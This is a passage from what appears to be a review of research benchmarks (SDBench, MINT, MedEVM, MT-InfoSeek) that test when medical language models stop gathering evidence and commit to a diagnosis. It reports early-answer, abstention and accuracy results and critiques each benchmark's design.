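A version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 addresses some of these objections. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the complex cases. Unaided physicians solved 22%, and those who could consult textbooks and online references solved 36%. Barring physicians from using references had therefore put them at a disadvantage, but most of the gap remained when they were allowed to use them. The comparison still did not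 include specialists or teams.

The researchers also added more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These cases are better evidence about ordinary patients, though accuracy doesn't show how many needless tests the patients would have had. Microsoft plans a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, comparing the system's assessments with those of physicians.

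GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models. That fits the 2025 results, in which orchestration added little to o3's accuracy. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases. News reports differ on how much it saved. IT之家 says it cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians, while EconoTimes says it cost less than half as much as comparison systems.

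According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, Microsoft also plans to release SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator to researchers. Other groups could then test whether the savings hold at different prices, or when a single model is also told to economise.

*GraphDx* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested MAI-DxO with two older models and reported less favourable results. With DeepSeek-V3 on hospital records, MAI-DxO spent an average of $1,497 per case, compared with $340 for GraphDx. With the smaller Llama-3.3, MAI-DxO's diagnostic score on another set of cases fell from 8.05 to 5.38. GraphDx's developers have an interest in such results, and they used different cases and cost estimates, but the findings still give reason to doubt that the panel controls spending equally well with every model.

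Later projects also give the doctor model less freedom than SDBench does. *CDPR* (2026) prices every examination in dollars and sets a hard total budget, so running out of money can end the investigation much as a turn limit does. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) replaces free-form requests with a fixed set of evidence types, on the grounds that free-form requests are harder for clinicians to audit.

*Safe to Stop?* (2026) combines test prices with a limit on the risk of stopping, using the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. If the system orders a test that is not in the patient's record, it pays the full price and gets no result. This avoids relying on invented evidence, but it can penalise a sensible test only because the patient's physicians did not order it.

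## MINT: waiting for evidence that arrives in a fixed order

In SDBench, the doctor model chooses which evidence to request and when to stop, and a poor result can come from either choice. A tester can remove the first choice by supplying the evidence in a fixed order, one item per turn. Every model then has the same facts at each turn and decides only what the diagnosis is and when to give it.

MINT, the Medical Incremental N-Turn Benchmark, presents evidence in a fixed order. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in April with results for 11 models, most of which now have successors.

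### How MINT cuts up a case

The 1,035 cases come from five collections of multiple-choice medical questions. MedQA supplies 600, and the rest come from MedMCQA, MedBullets and two sets of dermatology cases. The language model Qwen3-32B split each case into pieces, gave each piece one of 13 labels, such as "past medical history" or "lab results", and reworded it as a natural sentence. In one example, a short paragraph about a 66-year-old man becomes five pieces: his age and sex, his fatigue, his high blood pressure, his three beers a day, and his temperature and pulse. The median case has nine turns. Fang and colleagues also made versions with exactly 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns.

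To check that the cutting had not lost information, the researchers joined the pieces back into a single prompt and compared the models' accuracy on it with their accuracy on the original text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, had used the same method and check on programming, mathematics and writing tasks. The check would miss the loss of a detail that the models did not need for choosing the right option, even if it would have helped a physician decide when to stop.

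### The question first or the question last

In the main condition, the model sees the diagnostic question and the answer options on the first turn, before any facts about the patient. The instructions tell it to wait if it doesn't have enough information. After each new piece of evidence, it can wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, and it can change its answer any number of times. Answering does not end the case, so the model still sees the remaining evidence.

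In the comparison condition, the same pieces arrive in the same order, but the question and options come last. The instructions tell the model to wait through every message that contains only clinical information.

When the question came first, over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Fang and colleagues present this as a general finding but report it alongside a chart for GPT-5-mini, and the models differed widely. In cases with nine turns, Med42-70B first answered at turn 1.0 on average, GPT-5-mini at 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 6.5 and MedGemma-27B at 7.2. Across all cases, Med42-70B answered from the question and options alone 99.9% of the time, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

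Med42-70B also had the largest gain that Fang and colleagues attribute to asking the question later, at 62.6 points. On one of the dermatology sets, its first answers were right in 29.3% of cases when the question came first, and its answers were right in 91.9% when the question came last. But nearly all of those first answers were guesses made before it had learned anything about the patient, so the gain doesn't show how long a model should wait once evidence starts to arrive.

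### Accuracy and missing answers

The table gives three models' results on the 600 MedQA cases, in percent. The published accuracies leave out cases the model never answered. For example, MedGemma-27B answered 24 of the 62 MedBullets cases and got 11 right, so its published final accuracy is 45.8%. The column for all cases counts missing answers as failures.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Abstained | Right at the end, all cases | Question last |
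|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 38.0 | 75.6 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its full-information baseline, but its final answers almost matched that baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited longer and gave better first answers, but it gave no answer in more than a fifth of the cases. MedGemma-27B gave no answer in half of them. It was right about twice as often when the question came last, so it could evidently diagnose many of the patients it gave no answer for.

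The instructions may have caused some of these abstentions. They do not give the number of turns or identify the last piece of evidence, so a model might still be waiting for more when the case ends. When the question comes last, it signals that it is time to answer.

Fang and colleagues also found that models that waited longer before answering lost less accuracy. In cases with nine turns, the accuracy of MedGemma-27B's first answers was 9.3 points below its full-information baseline, while Med42-70B's was 50 points below. But MedGemma-27B abstained in 46.7% of these cases, so some of the apparent benefit of waiting may come from skipping hard cases.

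### Revising an early answer

Most of GPT-5-mini's recovery came from correcting its own mistakes. On MedQA, it changed a wrong first answer to a right final answer in 20.0% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7%. Since 23.5% of its first answers were wrong, it corrected about 85% of those errors.

Fang and colleagues report that commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones at up to 10.6 times the rate of the reverse. Some ratios for individual models and collections are higher, partly because right-to-wrong changes were rare. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern, changing 16.0% of its MedQA answers from right to wrong and only 9.6% from wrong to right.

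Answering early can also make a model's final answer less accurate. By the end of a case, a model has the same evidence whether the question came first or last, but Med42-70B's final answers on MedQA were right in 68.3% of cases when the question came first and 79.0% when it came last. For GPT-5-mini, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

Laban and Hayashi found a larger effect on four kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when all the pieces arrived together and 59.1% when they arrived one at a time. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation raised the second score only to 76.6%. The models often proposed full solutions too soon and then relied on their own mistakes. The stronger models may have recovered so well in MINT because changing the letter of a multiple-choice answer is probably easier than abandoning a half-written program.

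Models can also revise too readily. In the later ROUNDS study, Fang and colleagues gave models all the evidence from the MINT cases, then told them that experienced clinicians favoured a particular diagnosis, which was wrong. GPT-5-mini replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of cases, although it had received no new clinical evidence.

### Laboratory results and other striking findings

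Some kinds of evidence may prompt a model to answer sooner than others. To test this, Fang and colleagues took the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results and placed those results at turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn case, without changing the facts. With the results at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75.0% of cases. The share was 13.9% with the results at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. For diseases that physicians diagnose largely from laboratory tests, such as infections and hormone disorders, the share at turn 2 was 88.0%.

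This comparison exaggerates the effect, because GPT-5-mini has usually given its first answer well before turn 10, which leaves few cases where it could first answer at that turn. A fairer test would compare how often the model answers at turn 2 after laboratory results and after other evidence. The sample may also be small, since the three percentages are exactly what 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36 would give. Still, 75% is a high share for a model that normally waits until turn 3 or 4, so the laboratory results probably prompted some early answers.

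It is much less clear whether those early answers were worse. Fang and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall by up to 23.3 points and recommend saving striking evidence for later turns. The only 23.3-point difference in their overall results is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the laboratory results at the end. It was right in 92.4% of cases when the question came last, while its first answers were right in 69.1% when the question came first. The laboratory results came late in both conditions, so moving them cannot explain the difference.

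Moving the results made little difference to the accuracy of first answers:

| Model | Results at turn 2 (%) | Results at turn 5 (%) | Results at turn 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 |

Early laboratory results may have led GPT-5-mini to answer sooner while also giving it enough information to make up for the turns it had not seen. If a blood culture settles the diagnosis at turn 2, answering then is not premature. MINT does not mark when the evidence becomes sufficient, so it cannot distinguish such answers from premature ones.

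A striking finding can do more harm when it points to the wrong disease. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 internal medicine residents diagnosed 12 cases, some of which included a finding that physicians strongly associate with a particular disease but that was unrelated to the patient's problem. In complex cases, the residents were right 18% of the time when this finding came at the beginning, 36% when it came at the end, and 43% when it was absent. MINT's laboratory results are part of the patient's real illness, so MINT's experiment does not test whether models would follow a false lead in the same way.

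The opening complaint can also have too much influence. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on emergency triage, in which a nurse talks to a patient and assigns an urgency level from 1 to 5. The models read a growing part of each conversation and could commit to a level or wait. Most committed after reading a quarter or half of what followed the opening complaint, while three clinicians tended to wait longer. The researchers scored agreement with the reference level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same 50 simulated conversations, every clinician scored at least 0.887, and the best model scored 0.295.

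Waiting longer would probably not have helped these models much. When Srirag and colleagues made them assign a level at several points in the conversation, the models generally scored no better at the end than after the first four utterances. Deleting the opening exchange changed the scores, but deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Waiting helps only if a model can use the later evidence, as GPT-5-mini did with MINT's exam cases.

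### What withholding the question shows

GPT-5-mini was almost as accurate when the question came last as when it saw the whole case at once. It can therefore use evidence that arrives in pieces, and the low accuracy of its first answers comes mainly from answering early. This result does not show whether the model can judge when it has enough evidence, because the tester, by withholding the question, decides when it answers. Real patients want to know what is wrong from the start, and Fang and colleagues describe the condition as an analytic control rather than a realistic way to use a model.

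The two conditions differ in more than timing, because a model that sees the options first may interpret every new fact with those diseases in mind. Showing the question first but allowing an answer only on the last turn would separate this effect from the effect of answering early.

The options also make it easier to answer early, because the model can choose a disease from a list before it could name one unaided. Even with all the evidence, seven models in ROUNDS averaged 76.9% on the MINT cases with options and 57.0% without them. Handler and colleagues found that models often choose a listed option even when none is correct. Another limitation is that most of the cases come from exam questions, whose writers select facts that lead to one answer. A real patient's history may contain many irrelevant facts and lack a decisive one.

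MINT's instructions also let a model change its answer later and set no penalty for answering early, so it can reasonably give its best guess at turn 2 and revise it at turn 6, much as a physician writes down a working diagnosis. MedEVM, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), instead makes the first answer final and marks when the evidence becomes sufficient.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions to wait improve a model's timing. It used Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note is divided into up to five sections that arrive in a fixed order, and here too a diagnosis ends the case. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged the whole note insufficient for one.

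Without instructions to wait, the nine models made the vast majority of their diagnoses too early. When told to diagnose only on sufficient evidence and otherwise ask for more, they made far fewer premature diagnoses and more diagnoses at the right section, but they also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes were sufficient. The same trade-off appeared when the models had the complete notes and could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B made fewer of these errors but abstained on nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

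## MedEVM: measuring stops against the point of sufficient evidence

The psychiatrists who annotated Safe-Psych marked the section of a note at which a diagnosis became justified. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) locates that point at a single observation in each of 1,050 published case reports. With the paper's benchmark, MedEVM, which appeared in September 2026, a tester can classify every stop as early, on time or late, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

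### How a case runs

The reports come from journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *BMJ Case Reports*. Feng and colleagues removed the diagnosis, treatment outcome and follow-up from each one, and split the rest into single observations in their original order. The average case has 25.6 observations. GPT-5.4 added nine wrong diagnoses to the right one. Each wrong diagnosis had to match at least three of the patient's symptoms or signs, and something in the report had to rule it out.

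The doctor model sees the ten candidates and then receives one observation per turn. After each, it either waits or answers. As in MINT, it cannot choose the next observation and does not know how many there are, but here its first answer ends the case. A model that still waits after the last observation fails the case.

One case concerns a 56-year-old man who has been losing the hearing in his right ear for a year. The first observations describe an old ear operation, a retracted eardrum and the results of a hearing test. Surgeons then open the middle ear and find a clay-like substance and thick brown fluid. In the ninth observation, the pathologist reports a tangled mass of branching fungal threads, which identifies a fungus ball. One of the other candidate diagnoses, fluid in the ear caused by poor ventilation, had remained plausible until then.

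### The sufficiency boundary and the two timing errors

Let C(t) be the set of candidates that are compatible with everything the model has seen by turn t. The sufficiency boundary is:

t* = the first turn t at which C(t) contains only the correct diagnosis

For the man with the fungus ball, t* is 9. To score a turn, let s be 1 if the evidence is sufficient (t is at least t*) and 0 if it is not. Let c be 1 if the model answers on that turn and 0 if it waits. Then:

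premature error = c × (1 − s)

delay error = (1 − c) × s

Suppose a case has 25 observations and t* is 12. These are the errors for four possible runs:

| What the model does | Premature errors | Delay errors | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at turn 5 | 1 | 0 | Early |
| Answers at turn 12 | 0 | 0 | On time |
| Answers at turn 18 | 0 | 6 (turns 12 to 17) | Late |
| Never answers | 0 | 14 (turns 12 to 25) | No answer |

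An early answer produces only one error however early it comes, because it ends the run. An answer at turn 5 that misses seven observations up to the boundary counts the same as an answer at turn 11 that misses one. In their main results, Feng and colleagues therefore report the share of cases in each category instead of adding up errors.

A correct guess at turn 5 is still premature, while a wrong diagnosis at turn 12 is not a timing error.

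The boundary comes late in most cases, at turn 21.3 on average. A model therefore has about 20 turns on which it could answer too early and only about four on which it could answer too late. Early answers would probably outnumber late ones even for a model that chose its stopping point at random.

### Who decided where the boundary lies

Three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6-sol, marked the boundary independently. Each received the ten candidates and the full sequence of observations. Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three chose the same observation. A fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then judged each boundary three times and had to confirm it every time.

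The researchers narrowed 7,472 usable questions to 1,810 in this stage. They then sampled the final 1,050 from those, balancing the sample by disease system and difficulty.

Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds also checked 200 cases. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the items, and a majority judged 94.0% of the sample to be accurately annotated. When they placed the boundary themselves, their positions for the same case had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns, which is close agreement for sequences of about 25 observations. However, the paper does not describe the reviewers as practising physicians.

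### Early, late and missing answers from nine models

The table gives the percentage of the 1,050 cases in each category. The last column shows early answers from the same model in thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and the others from 2026.

| Model | Early | On time | Late | No answer | Early, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
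| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 | Not tested |

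Qwen3-8B answered early in nearly every case and was right in 10.9% of them, about the same as picking one of the ten candidates at random. The stronger models answered early much less often, but each answered on time in fewer than half the cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models gave no answer in about a third of cases, although every case eventually contained enough evidence.

A larger model did not always have better timing. Qwen3-235B answered early more often than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, though it also left fewer cases unanswered.

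### Knowing the diagnosis without acting on it

A model might stop at the wrong time because it doesn't know enough medicine to recognise decisive evidence. To test this, Feng and colleagues copied the conversation at each turn, forced the model to begin an answer in the copy, and recorded the probability it gave each of the ten candidates. This didn't affect the original run.

At t*, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models often have the knowledge but fail to act on it at the right time. These averages include only runs still active at t*, about ten cases for Qwen3-8B.

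In a second experiment, the researchers took the cases that each model had answered early and incorrectly, which the averages leave out, and gave the model the evidence up to t*. Across models, the correct diagnosis then became the first choice in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases. Many of the mistakes were therefore due to stopping early, but a substantial share were not, because the model still preferred a wrong diagnosis at t*.

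Some waiting also seems reasonable given the probabilities the model assigns. A model that gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 0.75 has not ruled out the alternatives, and it is instructed to wait until it has. Its delay may therefore come from interpreting the evidence poorly rather than from a poor stopping rule.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied a different setting, in which language models use tools to gather evidence, and found that the models rarely acted on their own judgements of that evidence by stopping.

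### The same evidence in a different order

If a model stops only when the evidence is sufficient, the order of the earlier observations should not affect its diagnosis. Feng and colleagues shuffled the observations before t* in up to four ways and left the rest in place. In 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two runs.

Much of this follows from stopping early. A model that answers at turn 5 has seen a different set of facts in each order, so a different answer may be reasonable. When both runs in a pair reached t*, and so had received the same evidence by that point, the outcome still changed in 6.2% to 20.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. This range excludes Qwen3-8B, which had too few such pairs to judge.

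Even these figures may overstate the effect of order, because the models are somewhat unstable whenever anything in the prompt changes. Changing only the letters attached to the ten candidates changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Adding a repeated observation instead of an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, also changed the next response in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Misleading evidence had a clearer effect. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted an observation that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. For the man with the fungus ball, the strong version was a test result suggesting fluid behind the eardrum. When inserted early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one.

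Even when the strong version arrived just after t*, the model's first choice at the end of the case was correct less often than with the weak version, by 3.9 to 17.9 points. Waiting past the boundary therefore not only takes more time but also puts these models at risk of error, because a later finding can lead them to drop a diagnosis that the evidence has already settled.

### Thinking mode and early stopping

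In thinking mode, all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested answered early in at least 94% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, its share of early answers rose from 35.3% to 99.6%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy fell for every model except Qwen3-8B, which was already close to guessing.

The models also became badly overconfident. On average, the six Qwen models gave their leading diagnosis a probability nearly 100 points higher than the next one's, but the leading diagnosis was usually wrong.

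*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests one possible explanation. It tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing context, and gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. A model in MedEVM could likewise use reasoning to build a complete story about the patient from three observations. Feng and colleagues did not test that explanation. The prompt also differed slightly between the modes, since it had to permit reasoning in one of them.

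Other medical studies point in the same direction but found much smaller effects. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that Qwen models answering medical exam questions were only slightly less likely to abstain with thinking on than with it off. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images. At the largest size, the reasoning version was less accurate than the non-reasoning version in most specialties. The near-universal early answers in MedEVM may therefore depend partly on its format, in which a model must decide whether to answer after every small fact and one hasty answer ends the case.

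ROUNDS-Bench seems to give the opposite result. Zhan and colleagues found that larger reasoning models did relatively well when they had to request evidence. Their example, Qwen3-32B, was right in 48.3% of consultations, compared with 39.1% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without the reasoning training. But Qwen3-32B was also 10 points ahead when both models had the whole record, so its lead of about 9 points in consultations is no evidence that it was better at stopping.

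The two benchmarks also make different comparisons. Zhan and colleagues compared the accuracy of separate models, while Feng and colleagues changed the mode of a single model and measured when it stopped. A reasoning model can be more accurate at diagnosis and still be more likely to stop too early. In ROUNDS-Bench, one request can reveal the entire medical history, so a model that answers after three turns may already have a lot of evidence. In MedEVM, a model might know only the patient's age, main symptom and a previous operation after three turns.

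Thinking can help a model weigh evidence it has already received. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) had seven models draw conclusions from sequences of letters. Without thinking, the models gave far too much weight to the end of the sequence, but they weighted all the letters almost equally when they used thinking. This helps little in MedEVM if the model answers before most of the evidence arrives.

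### Blocking answers before the boundary

To measure the harm from early answers, Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered before t*. Their intervention, Natural Gate, replaced any answer before t* with a decision to wait and removed the attempted diagnosis from the conversation. At t* it lifted the block without telling the model, which could then answer or keep waiting.

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, 32.9% to 50.5% of the cases changed from a failure to a correct diagnosis, and at most 6.2% changed from a correct diagnosis to a failure. The cases that became failures include some that the model had first answered correctly on too little evidence and then misdiagnosed or left unanswered.

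Natural Gate's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often a model answers early. It applied to 1,041 of Qwen3-8B's cases and raised the model's overall accuracy by 44.9 points. It applied to only 166 of Kimi-K2.5's cases, so although accuracy on those cases rose from 45.8% to 79.5%, overall accuracy rose by 5.3 points.

No clinic could use this intervention, because it requires t*, which is defined by the correct diagnosis. A real stopping rule would have to estimate the boundary from the evidence so far and would sometimes get it wrong, so the gains are best read as an upper bound on what such a rule could achieve by correcting early answers at the boundary. The gains also do not show that t* is the best time to lift the block. Any rule that makes Qwen3-8B wait for 20 more observations should help it, and one that kept the block until the last observation might help as much.

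Feng and colleagues also looked for warning signs that need no answer key. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a doctor model's diagnosis was wrong when it was given. The predictor used the doctor model's confidence, the change in that confidence since the previous turn, and the probability of answering instead of waiting. They measured performance as the chance that the predictor gives a wrong diagnosis a higher risk score than a right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding the last two signals to confidence improved performance for seven of the nine doctor models, and the results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The risk scores could be used to flag diagnoses for review but would miss many errors.

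### A system that checks the evidence before answering

EVD-Harness, the checking system that Feng and colleagues propose, does not use t*. It separates choosing a diagnosis from permission to submit it, and repeats these steps on every turn:

1. The system searches a medical wiki for findings that distinguish the candidates. The researchers compiled the wiki from other case reports and excluded those used in the benchmark.
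2. The doctor model reads all the evidence so far and the wiki pages, then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. It has to explain why the evidence favours this diagnosis over the others, identify anything missing, and quote the patient's record.
4. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. It submits the diagnosis only if the quotations match and the reviewer has accepted it without finding a gap.

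The last check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't test whether a genuine quotation supports the diagnosis. The reviewer makes that judgment, but it is the same model and may make the same mistake.

With the system, accuracy rose for all five models tested, by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 34.2% to 85.3%. The system mainly reduced the share of cases this model left unanswered, from 59.8% to 8.4%. The share it answered too early barely changed, from 11.3% to 10.9%.

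Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the three annotators and had marked the agreed boundary in all of these cases, but when working alone as a doctor model, it answered at that boundary in only 24.7% of them. Finding the decisive observation in a complete sequence is evidently much easier than acting on it when it arrives.

Most of that gain did not come from checking evidence. The system also changes two technical details. It shows the model only its last two actions instead of a long list of its own decisions to wait, and it uses a different response format. On a sample of 200 cases, the researchers tested these changes without the wiki or the reviewer:

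| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with technical changes only (%) | Accuracy with full system (%) | No answer: alone / changes only / full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 43.0 | 68.5 | 39.5 / 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0 | 46.5 | 63.0 | 14.5 / 4.5 / 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 5.0 / 6.0 / 3.0 |
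| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 56.0 / 12.5 / 8.5 |

The technical changes account for 37.5 of the 49 points Claude Opus 4.8 gained. The other four models became slightly or moderately less accurate with those changes alone, so their gains came from the wiki and the reviewer.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash no longer left cases unanswered once the researchers shortened the list of past actions, but it still did not stop at the right time. With both technical changes, it answered too early in 71% of cases. A long record of waiting may encourage a model to keep waiting, and a high rate of missing answers in MedEVM is partly due to how the conversation presents that record.

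The baselines also vary between comparisons. Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main comparison of nine models and in 49.6% in the comparison with EVD-Harness. Its rate of missing answers was 30.9% in the first and 5.3% in the second. Feng and colleagues describe both as the model working alone on the same benchmark, so a tester should be cautious about attributing a fixed stopping habit to it.

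The ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, suggest that the wiki matters more than the reviewer. Removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points, and removing the wiki lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5. Qwen3.8-27B answered early in 15.0% of cases with the full system and 19.5% without the reviewer. Without the wiki, it answered early in 47.0% of cases, even though the reviewer still checked every proposal.

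Some of the wiki's effect on timing depends little on its medical content. When the system supplied random pages, the share of cases that Qwen3.8-27B answered both early and wrongly fell from 26.0% to 12.5%, but accuracy rose by only one point. The larger gains in accuracy required relevant pages that compared the candidates.

The reviewer can also be too cautious. On DiagnosisArena, the model receives the whole case at once, so withholding a diagnosis to wait for more evidence doesn't help. Removing the reviewer there raised accuracy for all five models, by 2.2 to 7.8 points.

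### Is there a single point at which evidence becomes sufficient?

The definition of t* treats each candidate as either possible or excluded, but medical evidence usually makes diseases more or less likely. Suppose the correct diagnosis has a probability of 0.97 at turn 11, and the twelfth observation, a biopsy, removes the remaining doubt. MedEVM scores an answer at turn 11 as premature, but by Gorry's reasoning, a physician might be right to stop there if the biopsy is risky and the alternative disease is mild.

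The models' instructions contain the same tension. They require the evidence to identify one diagnosis uniquely, but also tell the model to answer once it can exclude the alternatives "with adequate confidence". A model that answers at 0.97 has arguably followed them.

The boundary also depends on the list of candidates. If the list for the man with the hearing loss had included another fungal disease of the ear, the ninth observation might not have been enough. With fewer plausible alternatives, an earlier observation might have been enough. A stop is therefore premature only relative to the ten diagnoses on the list, and a physician has no such list.

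There is still some evidence that t* marks a real change. In cases that models had originally answered early, the single observation at t* raised the average probability of the correct diagnosis by 0.245 to 0.333, depending on the model. In problems like those in MT-InfoSeek, the designers can avoid the difficulty because they know exactly which facts determine the answer.

The three annotator models may share training data and assumptions about what counts as decisive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent physicians. They also saw the whole sequence, which makes hindsight bias more likely. The human review reduces this concern, but it covered fewer than a fifth as many cases as the benchmark contains.

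To address the concern about imprecise boundaries, Feng and colleagues rescored the runs, counting an answer as on time if it came within one or two turns of t*. With two turns of tolerance, Qwen3-8B still answered early in 96.0% of cases, and the seven models in thinking mode did so in 85.5% to 98.4%. The tolerance did not affect missing answers, because those runs had no answer to compare with t*.

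The tolerance makes more difference for stronger models. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers fell from 36.6% to 21.0%, so more than two-fifths of its early answers came within two turns of the boundary. Some of these could reflect annotation errors, or be sensible answers given with high but incomplete certainty. The strict rate counts them the same as a guess on the first turn. The analysis is a good reply to the claim that the annotators were off by a turn or two, but it does not address the deeper objection that sufficiency is a matter of degree.

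Requiring unanimity introduces a different bias. It makes the remaining boundaries more trustworthy by removing cases where the annotators disagreed, but those are likely to be the ones where evidence builds up gradually. Only about a quarter of the 7,472 questions remained after annotation and the later checks. MedEVM therefore measures timing mainly in cases where a single finding is decisive, and it may leave out those where physicians find it hardest to decide when to stop.

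Finally, the doctor model never chooses what to ask, so it loses nothing by waiting, and decisive evidence is guaranteed to arrive. In a clinic, a doctor who never ordered the biopsy would never get the pathologist's report. Feng and colleagues leave active questioning and open-ended diagnosis for later work. If the model chose its own questions, t* would no longer be a fixed turn in the case, because the model would reach it sooner with better questions and might never reach it with poor ones.

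## MT-InfoSeek: problems where the needed information is known exactly

Unlike MedEVM, MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2026, lets the model choose its own questions. In its logic, mathematics and gene-regulation problems, exact rules connect the facts, so a program can compute after every answer whether the model has enough information. In MedEVM, three language models judged this. MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems, including a medical part built from diagnostic pathways, but most of the findings about stopping come from the logic problems.

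### Computing when the answer is fixed

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) introduced problems of this kind with exactly one missing fact. In the logic version, a model receives rules about an imaginary person called Alice and has to work out whether she has a certain trait. Suppose anyone smart is jittery, anyone both jittery and worried is pleasant, and anyone pleasant is worried. The model is told that Alice is smart and has to work out whether she is pleasant. It can't tell yet, but it can find out by asking whether she is worried. If she is, she must be pleasant, because she is smart and therefore also jittery. If she isn't, she can't be pleasant.

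Huang and colleagues extended the design to several missing facts. Let Ω be the set of all ways to fill in the unknown values without breaking a rule or contradicting a known fact. Then:

- The answer is known when every member of Ω gives the same answer.
- A set of unknowns is sufficient if learning their values always makes the answer known, whatever the values turn out to be.
- A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size, and k is that size.

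For the logic problems, a program checks a proposed set by trying every combination of values, discarding the impossible ones, and confirming that each remaining combination allows only one answer. It then confirms that no smaller set is sufficient.

Final sufficiency applies the same definition to a finished conversation. It is 1 if everything the model has learned leaves only one possible answer, and 0 otherwise. The model's answer does not affect this score, so a lucky guess scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for final sufficiency.

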